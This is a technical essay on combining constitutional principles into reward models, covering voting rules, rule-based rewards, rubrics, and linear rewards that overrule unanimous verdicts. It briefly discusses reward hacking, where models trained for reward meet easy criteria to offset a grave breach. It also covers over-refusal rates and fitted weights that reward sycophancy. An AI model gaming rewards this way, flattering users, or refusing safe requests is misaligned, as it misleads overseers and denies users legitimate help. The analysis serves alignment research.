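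They also make close decisions fragile. A model that contradicts its own earlier vote about one time in five, as in the repeated runs above, behaves as if each vote had roughly a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If such errors are independent, they reverse a three-to-two majority label about 22% of the time and a unanimous one about 1% of the time. The average of the five votes on A and B would move only from 60% to 58%.

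An, Nakshbandi and Du (*Differential Voting*, 2026) try to obtain the Copeland rule without rounding the labels, using a loss that levels off when the difference between two rewards is large. They prove that, for a single pair, the fitted difference favours the majority's choice. But with several responses, the loss still weights each pair by its winning margin, so the unanimous contest counts five times as much as the three-to-two one. As the levelling-off sharpens and the penalty shrinks, the training objective becomes that of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that overrules the fewest pairwise votes. Like the Copeland rule, it ranks a Condorcet winner first, but the two rules can differ elsewhere.

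### When the majorities form a cycle

Like the Borda count, the Copeland rule satisfies Pareto optimality but not IIA. Suppose the feedback model judges C too muddled for anyone to mistake for a doctor's advice. The principle on that subject now ranks C, A, B instead of A, B, C. No principle has changed its order of A and B, so A still beats B three to two. But C now beats A three to two, and B beats C four to one. Each response wins one contest, so the reward model gives all three the same reward and A loses its lead over B.

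Three principles are enough to produce a cycle if they have the rankings from Condorcet's paradox: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Abstentions make cycles easier to produce because a single vote can then decide each pair. For example, a cycle results if one principle applies only to A and B and favours A, another applies only to B and C and favours B, and a third applies only to C and A and favours C.

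In the idealised case, equal rewards leave the trained model writing each response as often as it did before training, so they do not settle the disagreement. In practice, small errors in the rewards can decide which response the model favours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours by voters whose preferences formed this cycle. After standard RLHF, the model named one arbitrary colour almost every time.

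Their alternative is the maximal lottery described earlier, a set of probabilities for the responses. To find it, let M(y, z) be the number of principles that prefer y to z minus the number that prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. In the three-principle cycle, M is 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A. If the lottery gives the responses probabilities a, b and c, its average margin is c − b against A, a − c against B and b − a against C. None of these can be negative, and they add up to zero, so all three must be zero. Each response therefore has a probability of one third.

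Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this solution without fitting a reward for each response. It uses the probability that one response beats another, and looks for the model π with the best worst-case result against any rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

In practice, the model trains against its own outputs. Halpern and colleagues note that for a single prompt and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. The usual penalty pulls the result back towards that model. In the colour experiment, a method of this kind named each colour about a third of the time.

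If principles were the voters, the probability that y beats z would be the share of principles that prefer y. Rounding this share to a majority label would again discard information. In the altered wine example, rounded labels would give each response one third, while the unrounded margins give A 60%, B 20% and C 20%, because B's large majority over C makes C a weak rival to A.

| Profile | Borda | Copeland | Maximal lottery |
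|---|---|---|---|
| Five principles, original rankings | B | A | A 100% |
| Five principles, one ranking changed to C, A, B | B | three-way tie | A 60%, B 20%, C 20% |
| Three-principle cycle | three-way tie | three-way tie | one third each |

Majority labels remove one way that Borda depends on how often the language model writes each response. As long as A beats B and C, extra versions of either cannot take away A's lead. But copies still matter in a cycle. If a duplicate of B joins the three-principle cycle, A wins two contests by beating both versions and moves ahead of C, which still wins only one. A maximal lottery instead divides B's one-third probability between the two copies.

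Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang that maximal lotteries also have a better worst case for average satisfaction than the Borda winner. Each voter scores every response from 0 to 1, and its votes follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a parameter η measures how reliably it picks the response with the higher score. For large η, the best achievable average score is at most about η/2 times the maximal lottery's, and no rule with the same information can guarantee a smaller ratio. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

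These guarantees hold on average over random draws, but each user receives a single response. In the altered example, the maximal lottery gives one user in five the muddled answer with no warning, although four of the five principles rank it below B. Borda would give every user B, which only the principle about doctor's advice ranks last.

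## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: adding up weighted rule scores

Constitutional AI and Inverse Constitutional AI both reduce each principle's verdict to a choice between two responses. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a method that keeps more information. It gives each response a numerical score on every rule, multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results. A weighted sum never produces a cycle, and adding a third response cannot change the order of the first two, as it can under the Borda and Copeland rules. But the result depends on the units used for each rule's score.

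### From true-or-false statements to a reward

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the feedback model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted to enforce a more detailed policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what style. Their policy assigns each request one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more considerate. For example, if someone asks about self-harm, it acknowledges their distress but still declines to describe methods. The third type, compliance, applies to all other requests.

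The researchers broke this policy down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They then wrote rules for which combinations are desirable. If a request calls for a hard refusal, a short apology with no judgmental language is ideal, a judgmental refusal is worse, and a response with disallowed content is worst.

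The grader is a language model that is given the prompt, the response and a proposition, and outputs yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the response's score on that proposition. Mu and colleagues tuned the grader's instructions by hand, using 518 responses they had labelled themselves. The largest grader classified about 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest about 44%. The method also multiplies the probabilities of related propositions to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. These estimates count as further scores, giving each response between 18 and 23 in total, depending on the response type.

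The total reward for response y is

R(y) = H(y) + Σ w_i · φ_i(y)

where φ_i(y) is the response's score on item i, w_i is that item's weight, and H(y) comes from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness.

To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, in such a way that the rules determined their correct order. For a request that calls for refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. For every pair in which y should rank above z, the fit tries to minimise

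max(0, 1 + R(z) − R(y))

This loss falls to zero once y leads by at least one point. For example, suppose the helpfulness model gives a disallowed answer 2 points more than an ideal refusal, and the grader scores the answer 0.9 and the refusal 0.1 on "contains disallowed content". If this is the only rule, its weight must reach −3.75 for the refusal to lead by one point. If the helpfulness scores were equal, −1.25 would be enough. A fitted weight therefore depends on the other parts of the reward it has to overcome, as well as on how much the rule matters.

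Reinforcement learning then uses the total reward directly. The developers train no reward model on the rules' verdicts, so the argument that fitting a Bradley-Terry model amounts to counting Borda scores does not apply to the rules.

### The experiment of 2024

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model similar in size to GPT-4. They trained the first only for helpfulness, the second with added safety data ranked by people, and the third with rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

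| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Rule-based rewards scored highest because they caused far fewer unnecessary refusals than the human data, although the human data produced the safer model. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection, an automated check found no disallowed content in 99.8% of responses from the model trained on human data, 96.0% from the model trained with rule-based rewards, and 69.3% from the model trained only for helpfulness.

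The human evaluation included only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal, so the safety figures in the table are less certain than they look. The first version of the human baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation because the annotators' data contained too few low-ranked refusals. The researchers added more by hand and retrained the model. The experiment shows that a weighted sum of rule scores worked well on one OpenAI safety policy in 2024, but it isn't evidence of how the company trains its models now.

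### Sparrow and later rubrics

DeepMind had already combined rule scores in Sparrow, a dialogue agent with 23 rules, such as not making threatening statements. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked people to provoke the agent into breaking a particular rule and then judge whether it had. They used these judgments to train a model to estimate the probability that a response breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, they averaged the 23 rule scores and added a separate score for how much people preferred the response. Because the two parts had different ranges, the researchers first rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation, which gave the preference score about as much influence as all 23 rules together.

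Later work usually calls such a list of criteria a rubric. In the basic version in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tests giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single number. The developer then doesn't have to tune weights, but there is no explicit rule for settling conflicts between criteria.

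Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, applied the weighted sum to a full constitution. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria, then kept the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate responses on these criteria. Each model also ranked the responses by repeatedly choosing the remaining one that best fitted the whole constitution. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted these rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which the chance of choosing a response next is proportional to e raised to its reward.

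On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the fitted sums for Gemma and Qwen agreed with conventional reward models about as closely as the reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on other kinds of prompts. Gaebler and colleagues then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tuned the three language models on them. Increasing the weights on four helpfulness criteria made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on types of harmful request left out of training. This suggests that developers can use the weights to control a trade-off between principles. But the researchers only selected from fixed sets of responses, so the experiment does not test what happens when reinforcement learning searches for new responses that exploit the sum.

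### Range voting and "scoring rules"

In voting theory, "scoring rule" usually means a rule that gives points for positions in a ranking, so the weighted sum is not a scoring rule in that sense. Examples are the Borda count and plurality voting, which gives one point to first place and none to the rest. Under either rule, a voter who barely prefers A to B has the same effect as one who strongly prefers A, as long as their rankings match.

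Under range voting, each voter gives every alternative a number on a fixed scale, and the highest total wins. If the only numbers allowed are 0 and 1, this is approval voting. The basic rubric of Gunjal and colleagues is therefore weighted approval voting, and rule-based rewards are weighted range voting with the helpfulness model as one more voter. The propositions match voters less closely because the class estimates multiply several of them together, so a proposition can count once through its own score and again through the score for a class.

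### Which axioms the weighted sum satisfies

Take two responses, y and z, and suppose every score is oriented so that higher is better. The difference between their rewards is

R(y) − R(z) = Σ w_i · (φ_i(y) − φ_i(z))

If every principle gives y the higher score and every weight is positive, every term is positive, so the rule satisfies Pareto optimality. It is transitive because it gives each response a single number. It also satisfies IIA when the scores are fixed, because no third response appears in the formula. Here "how the voters compare two responses" includes the size of each difference as well as its direction. Arrow's theorem covers only rules based on rankings, and a later section explains what comparable scores allow.

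Fitted weights can have the wrong sign. The Claude constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so it rewarded sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. In voting terms, Gemma's reward counted the ballot of the principle against sycophancy backwards. Such a reward can rank one response below another even if the first is far less sycophantic and slightly better by every other principle. The researchers also fitted a version that restricts each weight to the intended sign, except for two criteria about political argument. Without such exceptions, this restriction guarantees Pareto optimality as long as at least one weight is not zero.

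Unequal weights violate anonymity, because swapping two principles' scores can change the result. A principle with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three principles with identical scores and weights of 1. Mu and colleagues fit separate weights for each response type, so a rule's influence also depends on the request.

If all principles have equal weight, adding a clone of one gives its standard extra influence. Fitting the weights largely avoids this, because two identical criteria can share the weight one would have received. Gaebler and colleagues also checked their rubric for overlapping criteria before fitting the weights.

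### The units can decide the winner

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest. Response A gives full instructions for using a strong insecticide. Response B gives general advice and suggests calling a professional. Their scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are as follows.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Sum | Sum if harmlessness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
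| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

With equal weights, A wins. If the developer rescales harmlessness from 0–1 to 0–2, B wins, although the ranking under each principle is unchanged. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by any number above 4/3 has the same effect. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score doesn't change the winner, because both responses gain the same amount. The method therefore requires the principles' scores to share a unit, but not a zero point.

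A grader's probability, like the soft labels of Constitutional AI, measures confidence rather than importance, so 0.9 for helpfulness has no natural exchange rate with 0.9 for harmlessness. Fitting the weights to the desired orderings sets a rate from outside the scores. If the harmlessness scale doubled and the developer refitted the weights, the new harmlessness weight would be about half the old one and the order would stay the same. But the rate is specific to a particular grader, and replacing that grader with a more confident one changes the units again.

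Equal weights do not give criteria equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the average scores of responses that meet it and responses that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose all the weights are equal, and one response meets two criteria with gains of 10 each, while another meets only a third criterion with a gain of 30. If each response gets its expected score, the second wins 30 to 20, although it meets fewer criteria.

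Rescaling every criterion so that all the gains are equal can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tested this correction with the true labels available, counting a ranking as correct if responses that met more criteria came first. With Mistral-7B as the judge, rescaling reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their random errors. Clipping extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2%. With a stronger judge, clipping raised it only from 84.9% to 85.4%.

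*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from changing how criteria are weighted or grouped when the individual judgments stay the same, and suggests that the design of the criteria matters more. This does not necessarily contradict Fan and colleagues. Their scores were logarithms of probability ratios, which can become very large, so a single confident judgment could outweigh several others. A better way of combining scores has less to correct when they already share a narrow range.

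### Rescaling within a group breaks IIA

Many current methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sample several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those with above-average rewards. If the scores added together to make the reward have different ranges, one can dominate the total. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that adding two raw automatic reward signals let one dominate training by roughly a factor of ten and reduced accuracy.

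Standard GRPO adds up the scores and then normalises the totals. This keeps the responses in the same order, because it shifts and rescales every total in the group by the same amounts. *GDPO* (Liu et al., 2026) instead normalises each score separately within the group before adding the results, to keep distinctions between responses that reach similar totals in different ways. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that two responses with the same weighted sum can receive different training signals under this method. Separate normalisation also makes each score's unit depend on which responses the model sampled.

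The effect is easiest to see if a developer rescales each criterion so that the worst response in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the group contains only A and B, each response gets one score of 1 and one of 0, so they tie. Suppose the model also writes response C, which recommends burning the nest with petrol and scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. In another group, the model instead writes response D, which ignores the question and scores 0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness.

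| Group | A's rescaled scores | A's total | B's rescaled scores | B's total | Higher of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | tie |
| A, B and C | 1, 0.57 | 1.57 | 0, 1 | 1 | A |
| A, B and D | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.56, 1 | 1.56 | B |

C widens the range of harmlessness scores, so B's advantage on that principle is smaller after rescaling. D does the same to A's advantage in helpfulness. Neither extra response changes the original scores of A or B, so rescaling violates IIA. It still satisfies Pareto optimality, because it never reverses the order within a principle.

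Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range has the same problem. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) normalises scores this way, with limits on extreme values. If the group contains all four wasp responses and the weights are equal, A ranks above B under both methods. If the group contains four copies of D, the ranges stay the same, so A still leads when scores are divided by the range. But the standard deviations change enough to put B ahead when scores are divided by those instead. Standardising within the group is therefore vulnerable to cloned responses even when the copies are exact.

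Larger groups make the units more stable, because their ranges and standard deviations vary less from sample to sample. But the units still depend on what the model tends to write, which changes during training. The running averages used for Sparrow don't depend on a single group, though they also drift as training proceeds. Fan and colleagues' clipping method sets its limits from each group's scores, so it can violate IIA too.

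### Small merits can outweigh a grave breach

In any sum, high scores on some principles can make up for failures on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, and that training for higher reward encourages the model to do this. Suppose a response loses 5 points for giving dangerous instructions and gains 1 point for each of ten clarity and tone criteria it meets. A dangerous answer that meets all ten scores 5, while a safe answer that meets four scores 4.

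A developer can respond by increasing the penalty. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, sets its weights so that one violation of the highest importance outweighs up to five merely important ones in the same category, though a larger number could still outweigh it. If every criterion is either met or not, the developer can stop the others from making up for a failure on the critical one by giving it more weight than all of them combined. Graded scores weaken this protection. With a weight of 10 on harmlessness and a total of 5 on everything else, a response that scores 0.6 for harmlessness can still beat one that scores 0.9, because it loses only 3 points on harmlessness and can gain up to 5 elsewhere.

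If another part of the reward has no upper limit, it can outweigh any finite penalty, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes. Large penalties also have side effects. When Mu and colleagues replaced their fitted weights with hand-set ones, the models generally refused more safe requests. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made the model about as safe as the one trained on human data, which refused unnecessarily far more often.

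Some methods use vetoes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a penalty score to any part of the rubric where a response violates a non-negotiable criterion. It then averages the scores for all the parts, so good scores elsewhere can still offset some of the penalty.

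Sparrow used a softer veto when choosing among several finished responses. Glaese and colleagues converted the preference score to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the response follows each rule. A probability of zero for any rule makes the final score zero, but a probability close to zero has a small effect when there are 23 rules. If one probability is 0.01 and the other 22 are 0.95, the geometric mean is about 0.78, compared with 0.95 for a response with a probability of 0.95 on every rule. If the first response has a converted preference score of 0.8 and the second has 0.6, the first scores 0.62 and beats the second, which scores 0.57, even though the first almost certainly breaks a rule.

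A strict veto prevents this but gives up Pareto optimality. Suppose one response scores 0.4 for harmlessness and 0.8 for helpfulness, another scores 0.1 and 0.2, and the harmlessness threshold is 0.5. Both receive zero, although the first scores higher on both principles. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* raises the related objection that multiplying by zero makes two violations no worse than one, and adds that it would raise a negative reward. The paper instead proposes lexical priority, which compares violations first and uses reward only to choose among the options with the fewest expected violations.

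Gaebler and colleagues apply the same ordering when they give a criterion infinite weight. But even an infinite weight applies to the grader's score, which may be wrong. As they increased the penalty for sycophancy, their models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. They attribute part of the remaining dependence to grading errors, since the more sycophantic response sometimes received the lower sycophancy score.

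## Principles as directions in an embedding space: when training overrules unanimity

A Bradley-Terry fit that can set each response's reward separately never reverses a unanimous preference, because it ranks responses by Borda score. Real reward models can't set rewards separately, because all their rewards depend on the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that under this restriction, standard training can rank one response above another even though every voter prefers the second. Their voters were human raters. Hollender and Kraiczy instead treated principles as the voters and asked whether a more flexible reward model, or a better choice of comparisons, would prevent the reversal.

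### Responses as points, principles as directions

A language model represents each text internally as an embedding, a list of d numbers, which can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. In the linear social choice model of Ge and colleagues, each response is such a point x, and the reward model is a vector of d weights, θ, that gives the response the reward

r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d

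Each voter has a vector v and prefers the response whose embedding x gives the higher value of v · x. A principle such as "choose the more helpful response" therefore corresponds to a direction, and responses further along it are more helpful. How it ranks two responses depends only on the difference vector between their embeddings.

Training chooses the θ that minimises the total loss

Σ ℓ(r(z) − r(y))

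where the sum runs over every principle and every pair in which that principle prefers y to z. The Bradley-Terry fit uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). The embeddings stay fixed. This matches one way of building a reward model, in which developers remove a language model's last layer and train a single new layer in its place. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the embedding too, and they treat the linear model as a convenient special case.

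A linear reward can produce only some rankings of responses. If three responses lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the middle one can never come first or last, so a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Ten responses in a plane have about 3.6 million possible rankings, but a linear reward can produce at most 90 of them.

### How far principles really are directions

Hollender and Kraiczy base their model on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their embedding space. They present it as a simplifying assumption and consider it more realistic for a few principles than for a large pool of human raters.

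Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds, partly because it has no single agreed form. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for approximately linear concepts overwhelming, but warns that models store many features in overlapping directions, so a direction estimated from data may mix several concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version, in which all features are cleanly separated linear directions, is "almost certainly false", but that some interpretable features are close to linear over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends that any claim of linearity name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data on which it was tested. No one has shown that the principles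 of an actual constitution pass such a test in a reward model's embedding.

A guarantee that training respects unanimity depends more on the linearity assumption than does a proof that training can reverse a unanimous verdict. The guarantee may fail if the principles are only roughly linear. The proof needs only one possible case, and the reversal is more surprising if the principles are perfectly linear, since the reward model then has the same form as the voters.

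### One principle overruled

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the mechanism with one principle and three responses. For example, let the principle be v = (0.5, 1) and the responses a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). Their scores on the principle are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the principle ranks them a, c, b. Suppose also that θ must have length 1, as a stand-in for the penalties developers use to keep rewards from growing too large.

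The best-fitting θ is about (0.998, 0.055). The resulting rewards are 0.998 for a, 0 for b and −0.094 for c, so b ranks above c even though the only voter prefers c to b. The table compares the loss for this θ with the loss for a θ of the same length that points along the principle.

| Comparison | Difference vector | Loss along the principle | Loss at the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | (1, 0) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
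| a over c | (1.1, −0.1) | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 1.68 | 1.34 |

Putting a pair in the right order lowers the loss, and widening the gap between the two rewards lowers it further. Two of the three difference vectors are long and point almost along the first axis, so turning θ that way widens both of their gaps a great deal. The vector from b to c is short, so getting that pair wrong raises the loss by only 0.07, while the other two comparisons together lower it by about 0.40. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on θ's length to a budget, which training spends on the comparisons that reduce the loss most.

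Without the limit on θ's length, the problem disappears, because training could keep lengthening θ in the principle's direction and all three losses would shrink towards zero.

### Disagreement has the same effect as a limit

With several principles, no one needs to impose a limit, because disagreement supplies one. Suppose two of three principles prefer y to z. If s is the reward of y minus the reward of z, this pair contributes

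2 · log(1 + e^(−s)) + log(1 + e^s)

to the loss. The first term falls as s grows, but the second rises, and the sum is smallest at s = log 2, or about 0.69. A disputed pair therefore holds the reward gap near a finite value. If the disputed difference vectors point in enough directions to span the space, they limit θ as a whole.

Ge and colleagues built their counterexample on this fact. They used six responses, and Hollender and Kraiczy note that four are enough. For instance, let a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c′ = (−0.02, 0.01), so c′ is almost a copy of c. Two principles point in the direction (1, 4) and rank the responses a, b, c′, c. A third points in the direction (−1, 0) and ranks them c′, c, b, a. All three rank c′ above c, but the third disagrees with the other two about every other pair.

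The Bradley-Terry fit gives a θ of about (0.32, 0.22). The rewards are 0.86 for a, 0.54 for b, 0 for c and −0.004 for c′, so the fit ranks c above c′ and reverses the one unanimous verdict. The five disputed comparisons determine θ almost entirely, because the step from c to c′ is too short to have much influence.

If each response could have its own reward, the fit would put c′ level with b and far above c, because the Borda scores are 6 for a, 5 for b, 5 for c′ and 2 for c. A linear reward can't do this, since c and c′ are nearly identical points and must get nearly identical rewards.

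A gap of 0.004 would hardly change a trained model's behaviour, but a linear reward that misranks one pair of responses also misranks every pair whose difference vector points in the same direction, and the gap grows with the vector's length. If two other responses differ by (−2, 1), all three principles prefer the one further along that vector, but the fitted reward scores it about 0.41 lower. A small error on a pair of near-copies can therefore become a substantial error on responses that no one compared.

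The fitted θ can be written as a weighted sum of the principles' directions, like the sums of rule scores discussed earlier. In this example it is about 0.06 × (1, 4) − 0.26 × (−1, 0), so the reward gives the third principle a negative weight. In general, if some direction scores positively under every principle, a linear reward respects all possible unanimous verdicts exactly when it is a weighted sum of the principles' directions with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Developers who add up rule scores can impose this restriction directly, but minimising a loss on comparisons does not impose it.

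Ge and colleagues prove the failure for a wide class of losses. The loss must be able to fall below its value at zero and must be either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. The Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge loss that OpenAI used to fit rule weights both meet these conditions. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect parameter value in the published proof, but report that the theorem holds once the value is corrected.

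### More flexible reward models can fail too

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the linear reward with a more flexible one does not prevent training from overruling unanimity if the flexibility has a fixed limit. They first consider rewards that are polynomials in the embedding's coordinates, such as x₁² + 3x₁x₂. For any degree, there is a set of responses and three linear principles for which the best-fitting polynomial of at most that degree reverses a unanimous verdict. The proof requires a loss that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero, and the Bradley-Terry loss meets all four conditions.

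The construction begins with two responses at the same point and many others elsewhere. Two principles point in the direction (1, 0) and one in the direction (0, 1), and they disagree about all the other pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy compute the rewards an unrestricted fit would give if the two coinciding responses had to receive the same reward. They then place the remaining responses so that the function −x₁ − x₂ produces exactly these rewards, with enough responses on each of several lines that no other polynomial of the allowed degree can do so. Finally, they move one of the two coinciding responses a tiny distance in the direction (1, 1). Every principle now prefers it to the other, but −x₁ − x₂ gives it a lower reward. Because the best fit changes only gradually as the response moves, it stays close to −x₁ − x₂ and also gives the moved response the lower reward.

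The best fit falls along both principles' directions because of how the responses are arranged. Suppose the first coordinate measures helpfulness and the second harmlessness. Along each line in the construction, every gain of 1 in helpfulness comes with a loss of 2 in harmlessness. Most of the principles favour helpfulness, so the fit has to score the more helpful responses higher, and on this data it can do so by rewarding harm. The error shows up only when one response is both more helpful and less harmful than another.

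Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Such a network sums a fixed number of hinge functions, each zero on one side of a line and rising steadily on the other. For every width of at least two hidden units, they find a finite bound on the parameters and a set of comparisons for which every best-fitting network within that bound violates Pareto optimality. The proof again starts with two coinciding responses and a function that matches the ideal rewards, but here the function has several flat pieces with different slopes. Each piece contains so many responses that any competing network must match the function at three of them within one of the network's own flat regions. Three points that don't lie on a line determine a flat surface, so every optimal network must agree with the constructed function near the coinciding pair. Moving one of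 the pair slightly then reverses their ranking.

These results are consistent with the guarantee for unrestricted fits, which lets the degree of the polynomial depend on the responses. For any finite set of responses at distinct points, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response any reward, so it reproduces the Borda ranking and respects unanimity. If the degree is fixed first, however, someone can choose a larger set of responses for which the fitted reward violates unanimity. The construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2, 112 for degree 10, and 1,683 for a network with ten hidden units. Small examples are often safe because even a simple model can fit them exactly. If the three answers about wine and sleeping pills do not lie on one line in the embedding space, a linear reward can reproduce any differences in reward between them, so the informative answer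 stays ahead of the muddled one.

More capacity therefore helps with the responses in the training data, but an unrestricted fit assigns no reward to a response outside that data. A reward model is useful because it can score such responses, which is possible only because the rewards of different responses depend on shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues observe that this restriction, which lets a reward model generalise, can also break the guarantees of the underlying voting rule.

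Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the impossibility extends to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. No one has proved this, and a proof would show only that harmful sets of comparisons exist for each of these architectures, not how often training data resembles them.

### Choosing the comparisons

Developers need a restricted reward model, but they have some control over which comparisons it learns from. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards regain Pareto optimality in an ideal setting where the difference vectors have the same length and point in all directions equally often. The result also requires that at least two principles have different directions and that the loss is convex, differentiable, bounded below, never decreasing, and increasing at zero. Under these conditions, the fitted reward agrees with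 unanimous verdicts in every direction, including on responses that no one compared.

The proof relies on symmetry. When comparisons are spread evenly, each principle's loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that principle's direction, and a smaller angle always gives a smaller loss. Suppose θ ranks some pair against a unanimous verdict. Since every principle favours the same direction x for that pair, θ can be turned towards x, without changing its length, so that its angle to every principle's direction shrinks. Each principle's loss then falls, so the original θ was not the best fit.

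Equal length matters as much as even coverage. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in a plane where the difference vectors point in all directions equally often, but those nearer the vertical are slightly longer. Two principles point in nearly opposite directions, one with slightly more weight than the other. Because vertical comparisons are longer, less vertical weight produces the same reward gaps, and θ tilts towards the horizontal. This small tilt takes θ just outside the range between the two principles, which reverses some unanimous verdicts. Varying lengths do no harm if they are random and unrelated to direction or principle.

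A developer can equalise lengths without collecting new data by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This leaves every principle's verdict unchanged. In the one-principle example, it puts c back above b, but only by about 0.0002, because two of the three difference vectors still point in almost the same direction.

Balanced coverage is harder to arrange. Embeddings can have thousands of dimensions, and a developer chooses texts rather than vectors, so there may be no two natural responses that differ only in the missing direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest detecting imbalances with principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data varies most, and then giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons there. They leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need. In their conference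 abstract, they offered balanced coverage as a recipe with provable guarantees, but in the revised paper they describe the setting as idealised and the result as motivation for further work on dataset design.

Even coverage also depends on the embedding, since stretching one axis would make an even spread uneven. The clone-robust weighting of Procaccia and colleagues has the same weakness. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has any meaningful standard of balance. Directions may be rare because pairs that differ along them seldom matter to users, and a developer who gives rare directions equal weight is judging which trade-offs deserve attention.

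### Majority verdicts remain unprotected

The ideal comparisons do not restore pairwise majority consistency. This axiom requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking. It is stronger than requiring the rule to choose the Condorcet winner, because it covers every position in the ranking.

Suppose 51% of the votes come from principles in the direction (1, 0) and 49% from principles in the direction (0, 1). The larger group decides every pair on which the groups disagree, so the axiom requires θ to point exactly along (1, 0). With an even split, the best-fitting θ would lie halfway between the two directions, by symmetry. A small change in the shares moves it only slightly, so at 51% it is still near the middle and sides with the minority on some pairs.

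Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. A rule that met the axiom would have to jump from one principle's direction to the other's as the share passed 50%, and in many applications a compromise would be better. Their argument resembles the one for the Borda rule's compromise in the wine example. Pareto optimality has no such drawback, since following a unanimous verdict overrides no principle.

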